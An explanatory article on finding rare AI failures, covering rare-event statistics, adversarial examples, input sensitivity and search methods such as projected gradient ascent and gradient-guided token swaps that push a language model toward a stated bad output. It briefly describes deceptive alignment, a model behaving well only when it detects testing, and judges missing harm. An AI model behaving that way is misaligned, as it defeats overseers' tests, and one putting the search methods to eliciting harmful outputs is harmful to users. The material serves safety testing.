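# Finding rare AI failures through small input changes, and input sensitivity as a safety signal

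## Rare failures and why random testing misses them

A rare failure of an AI system is an unacceptable output that occurs so seldom that ordinary testing is unlikely to find it. A chatbot may refuse a dangerous request thousands of times and then comply, or a walking robot may fall once in a hundred thousand attempts. Engineers met the same problem much earlier in bridges and aircraft. In *Rare Event Simulation*, a review for engineers, Beck and Zuev (2015) call an event rare when its probability is about one in a thousand or less. AI developers now worry about events a million times rarer. One way to study such failures is to change an input slightly and measure how the probability of a bad output changes. This can guide a search towards a failure, help estimate how common failures are, or mark a particular input as suspect.

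### What counts as a failure

A model here is a function that takes an input x (an image, a robot's starting posture, a prompt typed into a chatbot) and returns an output y. A *judge* is a rule, program or second model that returns yes if the output is unacceptable and no otherwise. The *failure event* occurs when the judge returns yes.

For an image classifier the judge can be trivial, since the test images come with correct labels, but text is harder to judge. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, suggest that a tester could define the event "the model writes buggy code" by asking GPT-4 whether the code contains bugs and taking the final word of its reply. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used a judge that scores replies from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and counted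 0.75 or more as harmful. Every later number depends on the choice of cut-off, so *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses three nested definitions: harmful replies only, then also any reply that does not refuse, then also gibberish. Judges also make mistakes, and Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harm that the judge misses.

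A model's failure rate is defined only relative to a *reference distribution*, the stated probability distribution from which the tester draws inputs. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives an extreme example of how much this rate can depend on the distribution. The researchers trained networks of an early design called maxout to read handwritten digits. One such network misread about 1% of ordinary test digits, but when given 10,000 images of pure random noise, it assigned some digit a probability above one half on 98.35% of them.

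### Two probabilities

Language models usually generate text by drawing each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a probability distribution, so one prompt can yield many different replies. This makes two quantities easy to confuse. The *failure rate* is the probability that an input drawn from the reference distribution leads to a failure. The *prompt failure probability* is the probability that a freshly sampled reply to one fixed prompt is a failure. Wu and Hilton study the failure rate with sampling switched off, so each input either always fails or never does. Angell and colleagues study the prompt failure probability, which they call query-risk.

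Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, a study of simulated cars and robots, set out how the two fit together. Write q(x) for the probability that the system fails on input x, taken over all the randomness that the tester does not control. The failure rate p is the average of q(x) over the reference distribution D:

p = E[q(x)], with x drawn from D.

A chatbot that always fails on one prompt in a million, and never on the others, has the same average failure rate as a chatbot that fails on one reply in a million whatever the prompt. Asking an ordinary question repeatedly would eventually expose only the second chatbot, because the first never fails on ordinary questions. A test set with one sampled reply per prompt gives a fair estimate of the average failure rate p in both cases, but almost no information about q(x), the failure rate on a particular prompt x.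 A model can therefore pass a harmful request once and still fail it at least once in 10,000 tries, as Angell and colleagues found.

### The cost of testing at random

Suppose a tester draws N inputs from the reference distribution and the judge passes every output. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of N passes in a row is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%, so the tester solves (1 − p)^N = 0.05. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the same equation for small clinical trials. Since ln(0.05) ≈ −3 and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p, the solution is p ≈ 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting zero complications in any series of more than 30 patients. By this rule,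 a thousand tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 0.3%.

Measuring a failure rate takes far more tests than bounding it. The natural estimate is the share of tests that failed. Beck and Zuev give its relative error (its standard deviation divided by the true rate p) after N tests as √((1 − p)/(Np)), which is about 1/√(Np) when p is small. Reducing the relative error to δ therefore takes about 1/(pδ²) tests. For a relative error of 10%, that is 100/p tests, enough to see about a hundred failures.

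| Failure rate | Clean tests needed to bound the rate at this level, with 95% confidence | Tests needed to measure the rate to within about 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 100 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 100 billion |

When the failure rate p is well below 1/N, where N is the number of tests, the share of tests that fail is almost always exactly zero. As Wu and Hilton point out, a tester then cannot tell a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

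Random sampling has the advantage that its accuracy depends only on p and N. Beck and Zuev stress that the number of input dimensions and the shape of the failing region make no difference. Researchers therefore use it to check more sophisticated methods when they have enough compute. Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion random inputs from each of eight input distributions through each of their small language models, which had only one, two and four layers, to establish rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Even so, an event at the bottom of that range would turn up only about four times, which gives a relative error near 50% by the formula above. This inefficiency has since led researchers to propose estimators that need less compute, such as the one by Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*.

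Random testing for rare failures quickly becomes impractical when each test means running a physical machine. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company that decides one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company should then deploy the car only if its accident rate is below 10⁻⁸ per mile, which they estimate would take at least 100 million miles of test driving to check. Even 100 million miles without an at-fault accident would give only about 63% confidence that the rate is that low. By the rule of three, 95% confidence would take about 300 million.

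Their experiments show the same thing happening in simulation, where tests are easy to run. They trained a simulated humanoid to stay on its feet, using fewer than 300,000 episodes (separate runs from a random starting posture). The typical trained agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, a tester sampling at random would need more than 300,000 episodes, which is more than the training used. The expected wait for the first fall was 77 hours. Uesato and colleagues also compared 50 versions of the agent from different stages of training. Under random testing, 36 of the 50 never fell, so an engineer would have had no basis for choosing among those 36. Their safety varied widely, and a method that concentrated on difficult postures led to a choice more than three times as robust.

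### Why a failure this rare still matters

Even rare failures happen regularly when a system is used heavily. If a system answers Q queries and fails at rate p, the expected number of failures is Q × p. Angell and colleagues consider a system that answers a million queries a day and fails once per million on average, so one failure is expected each day. The chance of at least one on a given day is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%. (They approximate this chance as Q × p, which would give 1, but the approximation works only when Q × p is much smaller than 1.) Some days have no failures and others have two or three. Over a week, the chance of at least one is 99.9%.

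Real traffic far exceeds a million queries. In July 2026 OpenAI said it had more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). If each of a billion users sent one prompt a day, a one-in-a-billion failure would occur about once a day. Ruling it out beforehand would take three billion tests without a failure, equal to three days of that traffic. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) therefore expect that behaviour developers never observed before release will become prominent afterwards.

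All of this assumes that users send the same mix of inputs that the testers sampled, which is rarely true. Suppose a chatbot fails only on prompts in one language, which makes up a millionth of the test prompts. If the company launches in a country where one prompt in a hundred is in that language, the failure rate rises ten-thousandfold with no change to the model. Wu and Hilton describe two more worrying versions of the problem. In goal misgeneralisation, a model has learned a goal that matched the intended one during training but differs from it in other situations. In deceptive alignment, which they treat as a possibility, a model looks for clues about whether it is in training and behaves well only there. No number of clean results on inputs that such a model can recognise as tests would show that it behaves well in deployment. They suggest choosing a reference distribution wide enough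 to give every possible deployment input some probability, however tiny, and then estimating the failure rate under it. Those rates would be far too small to estimate by random sampling.

People who look for failures on purpose have no reason to draw inputs from the reference distribution. Uesato and colleagues show that, for anyone who knows q(x), the quickest way to find a failure is to try the input with the highest q(x) repeatedly. Their chance of success therefore depends on the maximum of q, whereas the tester has been measuring its average. Even an average of 10⁻¹² is not very reassuring if a prompt that causes the failure is short enough to post on a forum.

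### Adversarial examples

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a neural network can fail on inputs very close to ones it handles correctly. The researchers took images that a network classified correctly and used an optimisation procedure to compute a small change that would make the network misclassify them. This worked reliably, and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the altered images could look identical to the originals. They named these inputs adversarial examples. The networks had excellent scores on ordinary test sets, which had not revealed the problem. Szegedy and colleagues thought of the failures as pockets of very low probability, which are hard to find by sampling at random around an image.

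A year later Goodfellow and colleagues offered an explanation that needs only a linear model, one that multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every pixel by a small amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the total moves by εmn, where n is the number of pixels and m is the average size of the weights. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, while random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. If the weights are all of similar size, the noise typically moves the total by about εm√n, which is 28 times less for a 784-pixel image of a digit. Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. When ε was a quarter of the range from black to white, the error rate rose to 99%, though a person could still read the digits easily.

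They also found that when they moved an image steadily in the harmful direction, the wrong answers filled long unbroken stretches. This led them to dispute the idea that adversarial examples are single points scattered everywhere among normal inputs, as the rational numbers are among the reals. The difference matters for finding failures because a searcher can find a single point only by luck, but can move towards a broad region if something measurable changes along the way.

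### Information from tests that pass

In structural engineering, something measurable usually changes as a structure nears failure. Beck and Zuev define failure as a performance quantity, such as the sway of a building in an earthquake, exceeding a threshold. A simulated building that sways to 95% of its limit passes the test, but engineers would still treat it as closer to failure than a building that barely moved.

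A yes-or-no judgment doesn't record that difference. Uesato and colleagues call this the main obstacle in their setting, because failures are so rare that a binary signal gives a search almost no guidance. They therefore trained a second network to predict q(x), using records of earlier versions of the same agent, which fell more often and, they assumed, in related ways.

In other systems, the model already contains a number that shows how close an input is to causing a failure. When Wu and Hilton study whether a language model will output a certain unwanted token, they can record the gap between the model's score for that token and its score for the best-scoring alternative. The failure happens when the gap closes. One input may leave a gap of 0.1 and another a gap of 20, and the judge passes both. For a model that samples its replies, the number is q(x), the probability of failure on input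 x. Two prompts might each return a hundred acceptable replies even though the probability of failure is one in a thousand for one and one in a trillion for the other. Both q(x) and the gap have a value on every input, including inputs on which nobody has seen a failure. A tester who can estimate either one can tell which of two clean results came closer to failure, and which small changes move an input closer to it.

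## Input sensitivity and the distance to the nearest failure

*Input sensitivity* is how much the probability of a stated output changes under a perturbation (a small change to the input) of a stated kind and size. A chatbot's probability of refusing a request might barely change when someone adds a typo but fall sharply when someone translates the request, so a sensitivity figure means little without the kind of perturbation used to measure it. The *distance to the nearest failure* is the size of the smallest change to the input that makes the system fail. High sensitivity can make this distance short, but the distance also depends on how much the output probability must change before the system fails.

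### Images and other numerical inputs

An image is a list of numbers, and a tester can change each one by as little as they like. Let p(x) be the probability of the stated output on input x. The *gradient* ∇p(x) has one entry per input number, giving the rate at which p changes as that number alone increases. For a step in a direction v of length 1, the rate of change is the *directional derivative* ∇p(x)·v, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. It is largest when v points along the gradient, where it equals the gradient's length |∇p(x)|. In a random direction its typical size is only |∇p(x)|/√n, where n is the number of dimensions, which is why random noise mostly cancels out in a linear classifier.

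The gradient describes the slope at a single point, while the *Lipschitz constant* limits how fast a function can change across a whole region. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) gives the standard definition: a function f is L-Lipschitz if, for every pair of inputs x and y, the distance between f(x) and f(y) is at most L times the distance between x and y. A known L can rule out nearby failures. Suppose a classifier scores the right answer 10 points above the best wrong answer, and this gap has a Lipschitz constant of 4. Then no input less than 2.5 away can fail.

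Computing L exactly is NP-hard, as *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) notes, so no known method does it efficiently for large networks. Transformers, the networks behind today's chatbots, also rely on self-attention, an operation that combines information from different tokens and has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, self-attention does have a finite constant within a bounded region, but the bound on that constant grows with the length of the text and the size of the input numbers. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) therefore uses local constants, each valid only in a limited region.

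*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* treats the missing global constant as minor, because a transformer accepts only finitely many inputs, which must lie within some bounded region. This guarantees a finite constant, but it may be too large to be useful. If L were 10,000 in the example above, it would rule out failures only within a distance of 0.001. Engineers can instead design a network to have a small constant, or use randomized smoothing, which averages a classifier's answers over noisy copies of the input.

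### Why searches follow the log probability

When a failure is very unlikely, the gradient of p is almost zero even if the failure is close. The *logistic model*, the simplest model that outputs a probability, shows why. It multiplies each input number by a weight and adds the results to a constant b:

z = w·x + b,  p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here z is the *log-odds* of the failure, ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose p is one in a million at the current input, so z is about −13.8, and the weight vector w has length 2.

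The distance from this input to the nearest point where p is one half is 13.8/2, or 6.9 units. The gradient of p is p(1 − p)w, with length 0.000002, and extending that slope in a straight line would give a distance of 250,000 units. The gradient of log p is a much better guide to this distance. It equals (1 − p)w, which at this input is almost exactly w, with length 2. A step of one unit along w adds 2 to the log-odds and so multiplies p by e², or about 7.4.

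| Distance moved along w | p | Length of gradient of p | Length of gradient of log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.000002 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.000055 | 0.00011 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.0030 | 0.0059 | 1.99 |
| 6 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 1.72 |
| 6.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 0.99996 | 0.000076 | 0.000076 |

The gradients of p and log p point the same way at any single input, since ∇log p = ∇p/p, but they differ in size. If a search moves by a tenth of the gradient at each step, its first step covers 0.0000002 units using p and 0.2 using log p. The logarithm also helps when a search looks for one change that works on many inputs, because every input contributes to the sum of the logs, while the sum of the probabilities depends almost entirely on the few inputs already closest to failing.

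For language models, using log probabilities also avoids a numerical problem. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A reply of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.1, has probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Its log probability is about −230, which a computer can store easily. This approach assumes that the tester can compute p from the model's internal scores. A tester who sees only sampled replies must estimate p by counting failures, which is impractical at such low probabilities.

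The table also shows that equally sensitive inputs can be at very different distances from failure. Wherever p is small, the gradient of log p has length 2. An input with p = 10⁻⁶ and another with p = 10⁻⁴⁰ are therefore equally sensitive, but the nearest point with p = 0.5 is 6.9 units from the first and 46 from the second. To estimate the distance, the tester divides the gap in log-odds by the slope of the log-odds. This is exact in the logistic model, but in a neural network the slope changes along the way, so the answer is only a first guess.

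### Sensitivity in text

Text can't be changed by an infinitesimal amount, so a tester makes a whole edit, such as swapping a word or paraphrasing a sentence, and records how much the log probability of a fixed output changes. The tester also has to say whether the edit should matter. For example, changing "Is 91 a prime number?" to "Is 97 a prime number?" alters only one character, but a good model's answer should change from no to yes.

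Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, removed this ambiguity by using physics problems. They built 155 families of four prompts, in which the prompts differ only in one irrelevant detail, and used a computer algebra system to prove that the detail can't affect the answer. Their measure of a family's sensitivity is the largest drop in the log probability of the correct answer y*, compared with a base version of the prompt:

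S = max over j of [log p(y* | base prompt) − log p(y* | prompt j)].

The unit is the nat. A drop of one nat divides the probability by e, about 2.7.

Of 140 of these families, half caused a drop of at least 0.5 nats in the log-probability that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, gave to the correct answer. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model of similar size, 23% did. Only 25 families were sensitive for both models, so sensitivity depends on the combination of model and problem. The largest drops came when the irrelevant number almost matched the answer. In one problem, the answer was a torque of 6.928 newton-metres, and the prompt also mentioned an unconnected system with a torque of 6.9. The log-probability of the correct answer fell by 10.03 nats, which is a drop in probability by a factor of about 23,000.

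Gradients still have a use here, because a language model turns its tokens into lists of numbers and transforms these layer by layer. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, call the list at a given layer the hidden state h. If an edit shifts it by Δh, then

Δ log p ≈ ∇log p · Δh,

which is at most |∇log p| × |Δh| in size. They call the product an upper bound, but it leaves out the terms of second order and above, so a real change can exceed it. Those terms may well matter. In Llama 3.2 3B, the hidden states of two prompts with the same meaning started out almost identical and were about 70 units apart in the later layers. An image classifier that Liu and Chu trained for comparison mostly did the reverse, drawing images of the same class together. When they forced the difference between hidden states to zero at a chosen layer, the measured sensitivity fell, which is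 good evidence that the spreading contributes to it.

Their comparison of edits raises a problem for any notion of distance in text. They made one to three changes to each prompt and measured how far the hidden state moved. In Qwen1.5-4B, on a set of open-ended instructions, typos moved it furthest, followed by formatting errors such as extra spaces, then replaced words. A person would probably call a typo the smallest of these changes, but it can move the hidden state the most because a misspelled word breaks into different tokens.

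### Uncertainty and unfamiliarity

A model is uncertain about an input when its sampled replies to that input vary. A model that is evenly split between two answers under every wording of a question is uncertain but not sensitive to the wording. A model that always gives one answer to one wording and a different answer to another is sensitive, but sampling replies to only one of those wordings would suggest that it was certain.

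In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 1,000 trivia questions, took 12 answers to each, and used the variation among the answers to predict whether the model was right. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 50%. Spreading the 12 answers evenly across four wordings of the question, instead of using a single wording, raised the score from 83.5% to 87.4%. On Llama 2, rewording helped almost only the version trained for conversation, where six wordings raised the score from 79.2% to 83.6%. The version without that training went from 87.5% to 88.1%. These models are several generations old, and newer ones may behave differently.

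Still, uncertainty and sensitivity often go together. Mishra and colleagues trained a simple classifier that used the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, a standard measure of uncertainty, to predict which physics problems were sensitive. Its AUROC was 0.727, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A predictor of whether the model would answer correctly did slightly better, at 0.766, so many of the sensitive problems were probably just hard.

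An input is unfamiliar if the reference distribution rarely or never produces anything like it. Failures can occur on familiar inputs too. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, often cited as *Adversarial Spheres*, found such failures in a network trained to tell which of two concentric spheres a point came from. The spheres were in 500 dimensions and had radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network classified 20 million new ones without an error.

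The researchers then searched for errors by moving along the surface of a sphere in the direction that most increased the network's loss, its numerical penalty for wrong answers. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Every point on a sphere is equally probable, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs could not have picked out the failing points.

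### Estimating the distance from errors in noise

Random noise can reveal roughly how far away the nearest error is, without any gradients. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, begin with a linear classifier, which has a flat boundary with all the errors on one side. Such a set of errors is a *half-space*. Take an image that the classifier gets right, at distance d from the boundary, and add Gaussian noise of scale σ: each pixel value changes by an independent random amount from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. That part also follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and it causes an error when it exceeds d. The error rate in noise is therefore μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below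 t. Solving for d gives

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

Suppose a classifier gets 1% of noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, there is an error at distance 0.23. This distance doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, n, but the typical length of the noise, σ√n, does. In three dimensions that length is 0.17, so the nearest error is further away than a typical noisy copy. In the 3,072 dimensions of a small colour photograph, it is 5.54, which is 24 times the distance to the nearest error, but almost all of the noise is in directions that don't affect the result.

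According to the formula, making errors much rarer does little to push them out of reach. At σ = 0.1, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23 when the error rate is one in a hundred, 0.48 when it is one in a million, and 0.70 when it is one in a trillion, so making errors ten billion times rarer only triples the distance.

Neural networks have curved boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several image classifiers, some trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and others on ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused errors 1% of the time. They then looked for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the image in the direction that increases the loss and pulls it back whenever it moves beyond a set distance. Most images fell close to the line that the formula predicts, though the researchers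 show this only in plots and give no measure of fit. Their search stopped at a distance of 1. It can also miss the nearest error, so some true distances may be shorter than those they report.

The largest departure came from a CIFAR-10 model trained on adversarial examples. Its errors were further away than its performance in noise suggested.

The estimate can be rough for individual images. For one CIFAR-10 photograph, 0.21% of noisy copies at σ = 0.04 were classified as "frog". The formula puts the nearest "frog" error at a distance of about 0.11, but Ford and colleagues found one at 0.159. (They print the estimate as 0.081, which would fit an error rate of 2.1%.) For an ImageNet picture of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 were classified as a miniature poodle. The formula gives a distance of 0.246, and the researchers found a poodle error at 0.189. When they allowed any wrong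 answer, they found the label "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. An estimate based on one kind of failure can therefore miss a much closer failure of another kind.

*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) gives theoretical support for the approach where boundaries are nearly flat. It shows that the random noise a classifier can tolerate is then proportional to √n times the input's distance from the boundary. When the boundary is far from flat, this relation can fail completely. Ford and colleagues tested a network for handwritten digits that had been made resistant to small adversarial changes, apparently by learning to round each pixel towards black or white. In Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3, it classified 78.2% of digits correctly, against 96.9% for an ordinary network, so a noise test alone would have wrongly suggested that it was less resistant to adversarial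 changes.

### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

A mathematical theorem covers boundaries of every shape, but it measures distance from a different starting point. Let q be the Gaussian distribution centred on a clean input x₀, with standard deviation σ in each of its n coordinates. Let E be any measurable set of inputs, here the errors, and let μ > 0 be the probability that a draw from q lands in E. The *Gaussian isoperimetric inequality* states that, for every ε ≥ 0, a draw from q lies within distance ε of E with probability at least

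Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ).

Ford and colleagues use a consequence of this for the median distance ε* from a draw to the nearest point of E. If μ ≥ ½, then ε* = 0. If μ < ½, then

ε* ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ),

with equality when E is a half-space. The right-hand side is the same expression as before. Among all sets of errors with the same probability, a half-space keeps the typical noisy copy as far as possible from an error.

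The inequality bounds the distance to the nearest error from noisy copies of the input, but not from the clean input. For example, a classifier for images with 3,072 dimensions could be wrong exactly on images more than 5.7 units from x₀. With σ = 0.1, about 1% of noisy copies would be errors. A typical copy would be 5.54 units from x₀ and so less than 0.2 from an error, as the inequality requires. But the clean image would be 5.7 units from the nearest error, about 25 times the distance that the formula for a flat boundary gives. Ford and colleagues therefore could not have learned from theory alone that real classifiers have errors close to clean images.

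They also measured the distance from noisy copies of each test image to the nearest error, using 1,000 copies per image. For all five of their models, this distance was close to the maximum that the inequality allows. A classifier near that maximum can increase the distance only by making fewer errors on noisy images.

Gilmer and colleagues proved a related bound for their spheres that does apply to ordinary inputs. If a model misclassifies a fraction μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most of order Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, whatever the model. If we treat that expression as the exact limit, then in 500 dimensions the average distance can be at most about 0.10 at an error rate of 1%, and about 0.23 at an error rate of one in 10 million. Networks with three different designs all came close to the limit.

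A network that makes no errors avoids this problem. One of the three designs always has an ellipsoid as its boundary, and it makes no errors if every axis of the ellipsoid ends between the two spheres. When trained on 50 million points, it learned such a boundary and had no adversarial examples. When it was trained on one million, more than 300 of the 500 axes had the wrong length, but Gilmer and colleagues still estimated its error rate at 10⁻¹¹ or lower, because the mistakes on different axes almost always cancelled out.

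Real data need not share the geometry of a sphere. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the images and lies an average of 6.59 units from them. An actual network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3 units, so the data did not force its errors to be that close. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) analyses tasks in which an attacker's permitted change can turn an input of one class into an input of another. On these tasks, every classifier makes errors under attack, even one that makes none on ordinary inputs.

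### No equivalent formula for text

These results don't provide a way to turn a language model's error rate into a distance. A tester can't add Gaussian noise to a word, but can add it to the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. The isoperimetric inequality holds there, as it does for any set of points in n-dimensional space. But usually no text produces the failing point it guarantees, so a user who can only type words may never be able to reach that failure.

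If testers measure distance by counting edits, every input they consider is a real text, but the theorem no longer applies. A model that fails on 1% of random paraphrases of a prompt might fail after one more word swap, or only after a complete rewrite, and no established result relates the failure rate to the distance. The match that Ford and colleagues found between noise and distance is for image classifiers only. Testers can still measure how the failure probability varies across paraphrases, as Angell and colleagues did for harmful requests.

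### Steep but harmless inputs

High sensitivity does not always mean that a failure is close. In one physics problem from Mishra and colleagues, the task is to calculate the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 metres per second. The problem also mentions the laboratory's floor area, which does not affect the answer. As the floor area rose from 10 to 80 square metres, the probability that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave to the correct answer fell by a factor of 2.8 (1.03 nats). A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 nats would have flagged the problem, although the model correctly answered 36.0 joules every time.

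The same researchers removed much of this sensitivity by disabling four attention heads (components that move information between tokens) in one layer, but this didn't make the model noticeably better at physics. On 20 highly sensitive families, disabling the heads cancelled the drop in probability and on average reversed it. Accuracy on 40 other families went from 70.0% to 71.3%. The samples are small, but the irrelevant numbers seem to have affected the model's confidence far more than its answers.

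A model can appear sensitive to small input changes because of how its answers are scored. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven language models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. Much of their apparent sensitivity came from the scoring. Some scoring rules compared log probabilities, and others marked correct answers wrong if they were not worded exactly as expected. When another language model judged the answers, scores varied substantially less from template to template.

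That remedy has its own weakness, because a judge model is sensitive to the wording of its instructions. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tried five paraphrases of the judge's prompt. On a question-answering benchmark, GPT-4o ranked first among the tested models under some wordings and third under others. On a benchmark of open-ended dialogue, the ranking never changed. A tester can check for this by keeping the model's replies fixed and rewording only the judge's instructions, so that any change in the verdicts must come from the judge.

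### Inputs deep inside a failure region

Low sensitivity isn't proof of safety either. In the logistic example, after 12 units of movement the probability of failure is 0.99996, and the gradients of p and log p have both shrunk to 0.000076. Small changes barely matter because the system almost always fails with or without them. A tester who looked only at the size of either gradient would rate this input among the least sensitive in the table. The log-odds have a slope of 2 at every input, so their slope can't distinguish this input from a safe one.

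A small change to an image can move it from the steep edge of a classifier's failure region to the flat interior. In one CIFAR-10 example from Ford and colleagues, the network gave the clean image a 99.9995% probability of belonging to its correct class. At the nearest error they found, 0.12 units away, the network gave the wrong class a probability of 61.4%. Moving another 0.07 units in the same direction raised that to 99%. Even the almost perfect network of Gilmer and colleagues confidently assigned to the inner sphere some points more than twice as far from the centre as that sphere's surface.

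*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) recorded language models' confidence on thousands of factual questions and found high confidence in many wrong answers. A model that is confident in a wrong answer under one wording might still answer correctly under another. The study is designed to test this by combining 30 paraphrases of each question with four versions of the instructions. A wrong answer that persisted across all 120 combinations would show almost no sensitivity to wording, so a tester would need an independent way to check the answer to recognise the failure.

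## Searching for a failure by small changes to the input

A tester can search for a failure by hill climbing. They change the input slightly, keep the change if it raises a score that tends to rise as the input gets closer to causing a failure, and repeat until the judge reports a failure. The score might be the log probability of a stated bad output, a classifier's score for a wrong label minus its score for the right one, or a grade from a judge model. Search methods differ mainly in how they choose the next change, which depends on the tester's access to the model. A developer who has the model's weights can compute gradients. A tester without the weights may still receive output probabilities, which let them calculate the score of any input they try. A tester who sees only sampled replies has to estimate the score from those replies.

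### Projected gradient ascent on an image

For images, the usual method is *projected gradient ascent*, which Ford and colleagues used under the name projected gradient descent. The tester chooses an image x₀ that the network classifies correctly, a step length a, and a limit r on how far the changed image may be from x₀. Each round of the search then has six steps:

1. Run the network on the current image x and compute the score.
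2. Compute the gradient g of the score with respect to the pixels by backpropagation, which works backwards through the network's layers. This takes roughly twice as long as running the network, however many pixels the image has.
3. Move uphill to x + a·g/|g|.
4. Measure the distance d between the new image and x₀. If d is greater than r, shrink the whole change by a factor of r/d, which puts the image exactly on the limit. This is the projection.
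5. Reset any pixel that is now darker than black or brighter than white to the nearest valid value.
6. Stop if the judge reports a failure. Otherwise begin another round.

In the logistic model of the previous section, the failure probability starts at one in a million and the weight vector has length 2, so a step of 0.5 adds 1 to the log-odds. The fourteenth step takes the failure probability past one half. If the limit is 5 units, the search reaches it after ten steps, at a failure probability of about 2%, and the projection cancels every later step. In a neural network, the gradient changes direction as the image moves, so the search can often keep raising the failure probability by moving along the limit. The result depends on the starting point, so testers usually repeat the search from several random points near x₀.

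Some testers limit how much each pixel can change rather than the total distance. Each step is then a small version of Goodfellow and colleagues' attack on their linear classifier, but it uses the signs of the gradient instead of the signs of the weights.

### Swapping tokens in text

The list of numbers that first represents a token inside a language model is called its embedding. Most such lists correspond to no token, so instead of following the gradient, the search has to jump from one token's embedding to another's. Let e be the embedding of the current token at some position, e′ the embedding of a possible replacement, and g the gradient of log p with respect to e. The first-order estimate of the effect of the swap is

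Δ log p ≈ g · (e′ − e).

The tester chooses an edit using the same approximation that Liu and Chu applied to hidden states. With a prompt of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, there are about two million single swaps, and trying each one would take two million runs of the model. Instead, one backpropagation gives the gradient at all 20 positions, and a matrix multiplication then gives an estimate for every swap. The tester runs the model on perhaps 200 of the swaps with the highest estimates, keeps the best, and computes new gradients before the next swap.

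The tester can't skip those 200 runs, because the estimate assumes that the slope stays constant over the whole jump. Suppose that, in some direction, a move of length s changes log p by 2s − s². The slope at the start is 2, so for a token 0.5 units away the estimate is +1, and the true change is +0.75. For a token 3 units away, the estimate is +6, but the true change is −3. The more distant token gets a much higher estimate even though it makes the failure less likely.

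Text also causes problems that images don't. When a user types the words found by a search, the model may split them into different tokens from the ones the search tested, so the tester should check the final prompt as plain text. An unrestricted search also tends to produce gibberish, because the score doesn't reward natural sentences. To find inputs that ordinary users might type, a tester can allow only synonyms or subtract a penalty for improbable text from the score.

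### Searching without gradients

A tester who can see only the network's score can estimate the gradient by *finite differences*. They change one input number by a small amount h, record the change in the score, divide it by h, and repeat for every other number. A colour image from CIFAR-10 has 3,072 numbers, so one gradient takes 3,073 runs of the network, including one on the unchanged image.

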